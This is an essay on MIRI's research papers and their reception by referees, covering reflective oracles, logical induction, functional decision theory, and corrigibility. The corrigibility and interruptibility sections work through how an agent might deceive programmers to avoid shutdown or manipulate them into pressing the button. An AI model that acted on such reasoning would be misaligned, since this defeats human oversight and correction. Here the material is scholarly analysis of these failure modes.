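FairBot reasons about its opponent's code. A program that instead runs its opponent's code to predict what it will do will loop forever if the opponent does the same. Game theory traditionally avoids this problem by treating players as special objects, separate from the world they act in. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) treats them as ordinary programs in an ordinary environment and gives them an imaginary device to consult.

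The device, an oracle, takes a program M and a number p and answers the question "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M may itself consult the oracle. A reflective oracle follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, either answer is allowed, and the oracle may choose at random.

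The last rule deals with the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the borderline case where the rule allows a random answer.

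The oracle's answers affect what programs do, and therefore which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is a fixed point, a set of answers that leads programs to behave exactly as it describes. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one always exists.

The same loop produces Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An agent with two options queries the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when option 1 has the higher expected value, and it acts on the answer. Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, where the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the second agent played heads more than half the time, heads would be the first agent's better option, so the oracle's answer would make the first agent always play heads. Tails would then be better for the second agent, so the oracle's answer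 would make it always play tails, contradicting the assumption. Any other imbalance leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both agents play heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved in general that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle obeys its rules on the questions they ask, and that every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. The version in the LORI proceedings is only five pages long, and the general existence proof is in an appendix to the longer preprint. The result suited LORI because it is about the foundations of game theory, and it does not depend on whether such agents would be safe.

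### The grain of truth problem

The main use of reflective oracles came a year later. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved that players who learn by Bayes' rule in an endlessly repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who hold beliefs about that same set.

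Some small sets of strategies contain a best response to any belief about which member of the set the opponent is using. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, removes this property because the best response may then lie outside the set. A player that predicts a set of strategies usually has to be more complex than any strategy in the set.

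In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) studied the class of everything that a randomised program with access to a reflective oracle can compute. They proved that this class includes a Bayesian learner's prediction averaged over the whole class, as well as the best strategy against that prediction. The class therefore contains all computable strategies along with ideal learners that reason about the class. They also showed that an ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracle with answers that get closer and closer to the right ones, though nobody can tell at any point how close they are.

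The result has several limits, some of which the paper sets out. If the players do not know what game they are in, Bayesian learners may never reach an equilibrium. In one example of matching pennies, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads. Either could easily do better, but each starts with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so it never tests that belief. Leike and colleagues avoided this problem with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then picks again. The randomness makes the agent explore, and such agents do approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues also called the solution "purely theoretical". All players have to share one oracle, and that oracle in effect determines in advance which of the possible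 equilibria they will reach.

The UAI paper states its theorems about several interacting agents without proofs. The proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), so a referee who read only the submission could not have checked them. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, wrote that the conference version "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It had concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, whereas the original problem was about Bayesian players in a known game. The 2025 paper solves the original problem and extends the oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs.

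The convergence result for Thompson sampling stands, which limited the damage, but the claim in the paper's title was faulty. Passing review at a highly ranked conference had not shown that the claim was fully proved, and it had little bearing on safety because Leike and colleagues presented the work as a contribution to game theory and reinforcement learning.

### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Most goals give an agent reasons to resist correction, since it will achieve less of almost any goal after someone switches it off.

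"Corrigibility" studies a small version of the shutdown problem. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. The programmers need to combine an ordinary goal, which may contain mistakes, with a goal that rewards shutting down. The combined goal should make the agent shut down when the programmers press the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also ensure that any new agents it builds obey the button, and should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

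The obvious combination is to reward ordinary work if nobody presses the button and shutting down if somebody does. Whether this works depends on the size of the shutdown reward. In an invented example, ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent, the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, and the agent can give up 1 unit of work to deceive them, which cuts the probability to 0.1. If shutting down is worth 2, honesty has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and deception has one of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent deceives them.

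A large reward for shutting down causes the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the programmers alone is worth 15. Giving up 1 unit to alarm them, so that they press the button with probability 0.9, is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Soares and colleagues proved that, even when the agent must give something up to manipulate the programmers, a low enough reward makes it worthwhile to discourage them from pressing the button, and a high enough reward makes it worthwhile to encourage them. They warned that an agent with too high a reward might do deliberate harm to get itself switched off.

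With the numbers above, the agent gains nothing from either trick if the shutdown reward lies between 7.75 and 10.25. As manipulation takes less effort, that range narrows towards exactly 10, the value of ordinary work. One possible solution is to make the agent indifferent to the button. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had explored this idea with the example of an AI wired to explosives and a guard holding the detonator. The designers adjust the shutdown reward after each possible action so that the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button.

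Indifference removes the agent's reason to try to control whether the button is pressed, but gives it no reason to keep the button working. Because the agent values the two outcomes equally, it ranks its actions by how well they turn out if nobody presses the button. It has no reason to repair a broken button or to maintain equipment that it would need only for shutting down. If a successor without a button takes slightly fewer resources to build, the agent will build that one. *Utility indifference*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, lists wanting to preserve the switch as the first thing a solution should achieve, which plain indifference does not. Soares and colleagues reported that no proposal had been shown to meet all their conditions and called the problem "wide-open".

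The paper proves that simple approaches fail and defines a problem, which is a modest mathematical result. The AAAI workshop on AI and ethics was more likely than ITP to choose papers for their bearing on safety, though it probably reviewed them less closely. Philosophers later took up the problem in refereed journals, which is better evidence of the paper's value than its acceptance at the workshop. Elliott Thornley, then at Oxford, presented the problem to decision theorists as an engineering problem that they should work on. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) turns one of the failures into a proposal. It suggests giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped human control, and argues that the danger of the AI manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious.

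### Learning under interruption

The agent in *Corrigibility* knows about the button from the start. Most practical agents learn by trial and error, and they may learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, UAI 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. The robot learns that going out often brings no reward, so it stays indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

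Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as the operator temporarily overriding the agent's choices. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns in the long run to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table estimating how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After every step, they update the entry for the action just taken, using the reward received plus a discounted value for what comes next. For that value, Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, even if the agent does something else, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. So when an operator forces a bad action, its low value is carried into Sarsa's update but not Q-learning's.

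"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. The counterexample for Sarsa has two situations. In the first, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second, where it can earn 1 again but an interruption would force it to take 0. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, it updates its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

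These theorems hold in the limit, for an environment with finitely many situations that the agent can keep revisiting. The probability of interruption can approach 1 only slowly, because an agent interrupted every time from the start would never explore enough. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to do well in any deterministic computable environment. They left open whether methods that adjust an agent's policy directly can be made safe in the same way.

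Because the indifferent agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it, it again has no reason to keep the button working or to prepare for a stop. *Safely Interruptible Agents* notes that interruptions scheduled in advance, such as one every night at 2am, may need a completely different solution, because an operator would want the agent to prepare for them. It also assumes that the designers got the reward right, so it does not deal with the mistaken goals that worried Soares and colleagues. Still, among the refereed conference papers, it connects a safety problem most directly to algorithms that people used. UAI's referees could judge both the theorem and its interest for reinforcement learning. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) described it as a new angle on corrigibility, and later researchers have compared how other learning algorithms behave when someone overrides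 their actions.

### Quantilizers

If designers cannot write down the right goal, they can try to limit how hard an agent pursues the wrong one. In the summary of "Quantilizers" that MIRI posted, Jessica Taylor gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. The agent might cause a crash along the way, because its goal does not mention crashes.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that assigns a probability to each possible action and that the designers regard as fairly safe. It might describe what a person would do in the agent's place. The agent ranks all actions by how well they serve its goal and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the total base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q gets smaller it comes closer to picking the single best action.

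The safety guarantee is that the agent's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Let P(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be the harm it causes, which is never negative. The expected harm of the base distribution is then the sum of c(a)P(a). The actions the agent keeps have a total base probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1, and it never picks the others. Each action's probability is therefore at most P(a)/q, and the agent's expected harm is at most the sum of c(a)P(a)/q. This holds for any non-negative c, so the designers do not need to know what c is.

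With q = 0.1, a quantilizer can do at most ten times as much expected harm as its base distribution. Suppose the base distribution makes 1,000 actions equally likely, and the action that scores highest on the goal does 500 units of harm while the rest do none. Sampling from the base distribution gives an expected harm of 0.5. The quantilizer chooses with equal probability among the 100 highest-scoring actions, so its expected harm is 5. An agent that maximised the goal would always choose the harmful action, for an expected harm of 500.

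*When to use quantilization*, a later post on LessWrong, restates another of Taylor's results: if designers insist that no action become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, no other method scores higher on the goal. The same limit applies to success, so if people would find a good solution once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will find one at most once in 100,000. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Over five separate choices, the same quantilizer can make a particular harmful sequence up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as under the base distribution.

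The proof is short enough for readers to check themselves, so acceptance at a AAAI workshop adds almost nothing to confidence in it. The base distribution is the doubtful part. Ten times its expected harm is tolerable only if that harm is small, and the theorem does not show designers how to find such a distribution.

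## What happened to logical induction and the decision theory papers under review?

MIRI's best-known results of the period had mixed success in peer review. The full paper on logical induction, from September 2016, is still a preprint, but a short version passed review at a conference in 2017. MIRI researchers also wrote two papers defending a new decision theory. One philosophy journal rejected the longer paper, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published the other.

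### Prices on mathematical sentences

Standard probability theory leaves no room for doubt about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A mathematical truth follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly put the chance at 10%, but the theory allows only 0 or 1. Sensible probabilities also change as a person thinks. In slides by Garrabrant and colleagues, the probability that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7 is 10% after a minute and 1% after a day.

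The usual defence of the probability rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem can do this to anyone who is unsure of it. In the full paper, *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) therefore required only that a reasoner not lose unlimited amounts to a bookmaker with modest computing power, though it may lose some money to a better-informed one.

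"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner as a market that opens every day, for ever. Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 on every mathematical sentence, and the price serves as the sentence's probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. In the paper's standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

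The "traders" in this market are programs that buy and sell shares in response to the prices so far. A trader must be efficiently computable, which here means that the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unlimited. Garrabrant and colleagues calculated gains and losses by valuing a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with what the prover has established so far.

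Under that rule, a trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the prover establishes "A or B" but can never prove either one alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total. At least one is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

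The distant digits of pi illustrate the criterion's effect. Let the sentence for day n be "the digit of pi in position 10ⁿ is a 7". A program can write this sentence quickly, but known methods of computing the digit take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Suppose a tenth of these sentences are true, but the market keeps pricing them at 15 cents. A trader that sells one share in each of 1,000 sentences takes in $150 and pays out about $100, for a profit of about $50. If the price were 5 cents, the trader could buy the shares for $50 and collect about $100. It could repeat either trade forever, so a logical inductor's prices must approach 10 cents, where neither buying nor selling brings a steady profit.

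The trader also has to limit its risk. A share sold at 15 cents may still cost the trader $1 until the prover works out the digit, so the trader must wait for old bets to settle before it makes many new ones. The waits are enormous, but the criterion has no deadline, so a logical inductor can misprice these sentences for a very long time, as long as it eventually stops.

The answer of 10% also depends on the assumption that no efficient program can predict the digits better than guessing. If one could, a trader would use it and the prices would have to follow. Yuan (2016) pointed out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, which explains the paper to mathematicians, that nobody had even proved that all ten digits occur equally often in pi.

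### What Garrabrant and colleagues proved

The main theorem is that logical inductors exist and that a computer could, in principle, run one. The construction relies on the fact that for any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines the efficient traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them as the days pass, and each day sets prices at which the supertrader does not trade. Oscar Cunningham explained the construction in a comment on Yuan's post, noting that if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the supertrader could too. The supertrader never trades, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

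The proof requires traders' orders to change smoothly as prices change. This matters for a sentence that amounts to "my price is below 50 cents". The sentence is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or above, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, they would trade at every price. Because their orders change smoothly, there is a price in between at which they do neither. A logical inductor's probabilities for a series of such sentences, one for each day, approach 50%.

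Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 conditions that philosophers and mathematicians had proposed for good reasoning about unproved statements. They designed the criterion to meet only two of them, that a computer can carry out the method and that nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten more followed as theorems. Among the main results are these:

- The probability of each sentence settles down to a limit, and the limits obey the ordinary laws of probability.
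- If a program can quickly generate a series of theorems, a logical inductor learns to believe each one by the day it appears, however long the proofs are.
- Sentences that the prover can neither prove nor disprove keep a probability strictly between 0 and 1.
- A logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, and to trust its future ones.

As an example of learning ahead of proof, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Checking an output means running the program, which may take years. A logical inductor learns the pattern from early outputs and assigns high probability to later outputs following it, long before anyone could check them.

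The self-trust result bears on the obstacle Fallenstein and Kumar had faced with their proof checker, which was that a consistent logic cannot prove its own reliability. A logical inductor can hold a weaker belief of the same kind, roughly that if it later gives a sentence a probability above 90%, the sentence is at least 90% likely to be true. The belief is only approximate because the inductor must be slightly uncertain about that later probability. If it knew the probability exactly, it could predict more accurately than its later self on sentences like the one about its own price.

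The theorems describe what happens in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Every day it has to simulate a growing number of traders and then find prices that satisfy all of them at once. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that it fails their efficiency condition. It also cannot direct its effort towards a question somebody needs answered. Another condition is that a reasoner should become certain of a general law after seeing all its instances, but no computable method can meet this along with the others. The paper leaves open whether a logical inductor meets two more conditions. One of these, which matters for decision theory, is giving sensible answers about what would follow if something false were true.

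### A preprint and a conference paper

MIRI announced "Logical Induction" on 12 September 2016. That October, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the result would appear at a conference. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it was "being submitted to journals" and that MIRI's blog and newsletter would report any change in its status. In a public question-and-answer session the same month, MIRI (2016) also said that it was submitting the paper for publication.

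The version that passed review was the short paper by Garrabrant and colleagues at TARK in 2017. Its title does not contain the words "logical induction", so a reader searching for a refereed version could easily miss it. It contains the definitions, the main theorem, a selection of the properties and a few proof sketches. It refers readers to the preprint for the full proofs and the construction of the algorithm. TARK's referees could therefore judge whether the criterion was new and interesting to people who study rational belief, but they could not verify the theorems from the paper alone.

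MIRI's publication list in 2026 still has the full paper as an arXiv preprint, with no journal version. The list doesn't show whether journals rejected it or MIRI stopped submitting it. Its length would have been an obstacle at many journals, as it has more than 100 pages, much of them technical proof. In the October session, Nate Soares already said the time spent on it might have been a mistake. He thought the paper had been important to get right, but that MIRI could have written less, and faster. Later work on the subject appeared on MIRI's forum. A MIRI newsletter (2016) lists four posts there in the first weeks, including "Universal Inductors" and "The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex".

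The preprint got some informal checking. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of its authors, said that the group had revised the theorems and proofs several times and that other people had pointed out errors and unclear passages in drafts. Readers have since had ten years to find a fault in the main theorem, and researchers still build on it. This is good evidence that the theorem is correct, though weaker than a referee's line-by-line report would be. Refereeing would not have guaranteed correctness either, as the grain of truth paper showed.

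### How academics received logical induction

Scott Aaronson, a well-known complexity theorist, discussed the paper on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized. Bensinger reported that Aaronson thought it important and theoretically interesting. Aaronson was well qualified to judge it. He had argued in an earlier essay that any account of uncertainty about mathematics must consider how hard things are to compute, and Garrabrant and colleagues credited that essay as an inspiration. He was not fully independent, though, because the TARK paper thanks him for comments and discussions.

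Yuan's post appeared on the n-Category Café, a group blog read by mathematicians and philosophers of mathematics. He called it remarkable that the method could give true statements high probabilities long before anyone proved them, and hoped more mathematicians would take an interest. In a substantial exchange in the comments about what the theory leaves out, the philosopher David Corfield argued that mathematicians' confidence in a conjecture often comes from analogy. He quoted a mathematician's recollection that experts came to believe the Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional shapes, after William Thurston placed it within a broader conjecture and found evidence for its other parts.

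Benson-Tilsen replied that a logical inductor will learn any analogy that an efficient program can detect. If two lists of hard statements are usually true or false together, the probabilities on one list will come to track those on the other. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, found this interesting in principle but doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed. Yuan thought it was probably up to cognitive science to explain how people use analogy, whereas the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think.

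In the Effective Altruism Forum thread, Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI's research record, discounted the attention from blogs because it came from former staff or people already in MIRI's "sphere of influence". His point weakens the praise as evidence of MIRI's reach, but it doesn't apply to Corfield's and Shulman's questions, which were about the substance. The outside experts Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2016 had assessed two earlier MIRI papers on logical uncertainty, not the logical induction paper, though logical induction became a main reason for Open Philanthropy's larger grant in 2017.

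MIRI did not expect the logical induction paper to impress everyone. In the October session, a MIRI researcher made a prediction about machine learning researchers who already valued AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer can run. The researcher gave a 70% chance that, after a couple of hours with the paper, at least 40% of them would find it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. People with no use for such ideals would probably see little value in logical induction either.

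Some academic use followed. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the method the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and builds on its market. A simple market that paid out on proof would only measure whether a sentence is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues value shares in a way that avoids this, and the 2024 paper uses their approach for bets that no observation could ever settle. The theory has also been the subject of talks at the University of Cambridge. According to the notice for one, titled *Logical Induction*, it offers a way to decide how strongly to believe unproved conjectures. According to the notice for another, its good properties unfortunately hold only asymptotically. These examples show real interest among theorists, but not a large research literature.

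### Functional decision theory

The decision theory papers were harder to defend to referees, because they rest on philosophical argument and no proof could settle whether they were right. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a rival to the two standard theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act that would cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it should treat its decision as the output of a fixed procedure, like a calculator's answer to a sum, and choose the output that would lead to the best results.

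Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does, sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) reasons that she cannot affect her twin's choice and that defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she and her twin both defect and each get $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so both cooperate and each get $1,000,000.

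An EDT agent would also cooperate, since cooperating is evidence that the twin will too. EDT and FDT disagree about a case in which a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT, the agent should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Under FDT, the agent may smoke, because the lesion does not depend on the agent's reasoning the way a twin's choice does. Yudkowsky and Soares called the twin's kind of dependence "subjunctive dependence" and compared it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other.

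A deterministic procedure has only one output for a given problem, so an agent that imagines it giving a different one must suppose that a mathematical falsehood is true. Yudkowsky and Soares left open exactly how the agent should do this. Logical induction gave probabilities to unproved statements, but it did not settle this question either.

### The referee's report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, reviewed the functional decision theory paper for an unnamed philosophy journal. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Referee reports are normally confidential, but Schwarz published much of his in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) because the paper's authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why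 their theory had trouble gaining ground among philosophers.

Schwarz separated his reasons for rejecting the theory from his reasons for not recommending the paper. He thought FDT's advice was "insane" in some cases. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no chance of facing blackmail again. Schwarz found it obvious that the victim should pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because a blackmailer who can predict refusal would probably have left the victim alone. In another of his cases, a man knows that having children will make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's advice were not to have children, the man would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them.

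He admitted that he could not prove his verdict on blackmail to someone who did not share it, and he did not count the disagreement against the paper. "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers", he wrote. He thought a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments, and that this one met only the first requirement.

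His first complaint was that the paper shifted between two versions of the theory. In some passages the agent asks what would happen if she performed an act, as in CDT. In others she asks what would happen if FDT recommended the act. These questions differ in the blackmail case. Refusing to pay is supposed to help by making blackmail less likely, but a victim who imagines refusing is already imagining that she has been blackmailed.

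Schwarz also asked how an agent should reason from a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT in fact recommends one option, supposing that it recommends another would imply that a box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. He doubted that the agent's probabilities would still obey the laws of probability under such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to borrow a theorem from the philosopher James Joyce that derives a decision rule from simpler principles of preference, but it would not apply if the probabilities broke those laws.

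Schwarz thought the paper's repeated claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals was true only on a measure that favours FDT. Someone who already faces blackmail does better by paying, although a person whose character others can read may do better over a lifetime by being known to refuse. Soares had said in 2016 that MIRI approached decision theory by asking how to program a deterministic robot to solve such problems reliably. Schwarz accepted that this was a reasonable question for an engineer, but he would build an agent that follows CDT and either cares about other people or has enough pride to resist blackmailers.

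His remaining complaints were about scholarship. He thought much of the paper's criticism of CDT and EDT was unoriginal or mistaken, and that the paper ignored detailed replies by defenders of both. He also wrote that it failed to mention two close forerunners, Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. The arXiv version lists Gauthier among people with similar ideas, but it cites a 1994 work instead of the book and does not discuss that work in the introduction.

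Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have answered the report in print. A reader replied under Schwarz's post that his counterexamples were impossible if the predictions were perfect, since a blackmailer who foresaw refusal would never make the threat. The reader added that if the predictions were merely very good, such cases would be rare and FDT would still do better on average. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better across a population, but thought a fairer test was to compare results over many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) later simulated competition between FDT agents and agents following other theories. Good results there support the claim about populations, which Schwarz had already granted, but do not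 address his choice of test.

The objections about clarity and mathematical falsehoods are harder to answer than the blackmail case. A defender of FDT can accept that the victim should refuse to pay, but a theory that does not specify what its agents should imagine cannot give definite advice in new cases. Schwarz still thought the paper could probably have been published after more rounds of major revision. He denied that it had been held back because its authors were outsiders, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. The dblp database lists the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares as an arXiv preprint, and Schwarz cited it as one in a later post.

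### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

Another paper defending FDT, "Cheating Death in Damascus" by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, did get into a journal. They presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in 2017, and MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it, adding that philosophers had previously voted the journal the second best in the field. The paper appeared in print in 2020.

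The title refers to a puzzle that philosophers had discussed since the 1970s. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death will go to whichever city he has predicted the man will be in, and his predictions are almost always right. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. If he expects to stay, he has reason to expect Death there, so CDT favors Aleppo, but once he decides on Aleppo, it favors Damascus. FDT avoids this cycle by treating the prediction as dependent on the man's decision procedure. Death will probably find him in either city, so he should stay if the journey costs anything.

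The most visible difference between the papers is the co-author. Levinstein was an academic philosopher who knew the literature and what its referees expect, and such a co-author can help to prevent the unclear claims and missing context that Schwarz complained about. Levinstein and Soares's article also had a narrower aim. It offered FDT as a solution to a problem that philosophers already recognised as awkward for CDT, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares set out a complete theory, which they called "an entirely new decision theory", along with a diagnosis of both its rivals and a philosophical defence.

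They also had time to improve it. More than two years passed between the workshop and the acceptance, during which a revised draft circulated among philosophers. Soares may also have had Schwarz's report to learn from. But the papers went to different referees, and luck plays a part at journals that reject nearly all submissions.

The more academic presentation still left the theory's main gap, as Soares and Levinstein acknowledged: a full version of FDT would need an account of how to reason about mathematical falsehoods. Publication despite that gap supports Schwarz's view that the fault lay mainly in how the first paper made its case, but it does not mean that philosophers accepted the theory. In 2016 Bensinger had conceded that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's decision theory work in a significant way. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* observed that many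 in the online rationalist community took FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not. Its author had read both the preprint and a revised version of the Damascus paper.

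## How did MIRI's output and citations compare with academic norms?

MIRI published about 0.4 archival conference papers per researcher per year between 2014 and 2017, or 0.8 including workshop papers. One rough benchmark for computer scientists is 0.5 to 1 paper a year, so MIRI's output was low to ordinary. Its citations are harder to measure, but the mathematical papers seem to have had few readers, mostly people already interested in AI safety or in related problems in logic and game theory.

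### The argument of October 2014

In October 2014 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, posted *Tumblr on MIRI*, his argument with a physicist who wrote on Tumblr as su3su2u1 and wanted to judge MIRI by its papers and citations. The physicist counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in MIRI's entire history and called this "horribly unproductive". He wrote that most students who finish a physics PhD publish that many papers on their own in about half the time.

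He did not make clear whether "that many" meant six papers or 19. MIRI was 14 years old, so half the time is seven years. Six papers in that time is a little under one a year, which sounds plausible for a physics student with a supervisor and co-authors, while 19 would be nearly three a year. Either way, he was saying that one student could match a whole organisation. Open Philanthropy also used a graduate student for comparison two years later.

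The comparison depends on how many people were doing the research. Alexander counted 14 employees and associates with "research" in their titles, noting that a couple worked on social and historical questions. But MIRI had only one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and three at the end. Dividing MIRI's papers by 14 would make its mathematicians look several times less productive than they were.

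Su3su2u1 cared more about citations than about papers. He wrote that none of MIRI's work was highly cited, and that his own most-cited physics paper had more citations than everything MIRI had published in refereed journals. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because he used his best paper but left out MIRI's conference papers and reports, and because physicists receive about three times as many citations as mathematicians. He also complained that MIRI's citations came from an "echo chamber" of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Alexander checked a typical list and found many citations by Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, but also some by Hutter, Goertzel and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which he joked made the circle four or five rather than two.

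Alexander and Rob Bensinger replied that the mathematics was new, that hardly any journal existed for MIRI's earlier strategic research, and that tiny fields produce few citations. Alexander was then studying a psychiatric screening questionnaire, and nearly all the papers on it came from three or four teams who cited one another. He argued that a student writing about quarks, by contrast, has decades of earlier work to build on and a large community to cite her.

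Su3su2u1 did not accept that the mathematics was new, because he had heard talks before 2013 in which MIRI described Friendly AI research as its main purpose. He also did not think the lack of refereeing explained the lack of citations, because academics would have cited MIRI's self-published reports if the reports had interested them. MIRI wanted AI researchers to work on its ideas, and he valued citations because they show directly which researchers are doing so, not because they bring prestige.

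The reply about small fields explains the low numbers but largely supports his point about reach, since four or five people are a small audience for an institute that hoped to influence AI research. The reply about newness can be tested. If MIRI published little mathematics because it had just begun, its output per researcher should have risen after 2014.

### Papers per researcher

According to MIRI's own reports, Yudkowsky was its only full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014. Fallenstein and Soares joined in April, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), so the year comes to an estimated 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5 researcher-years.

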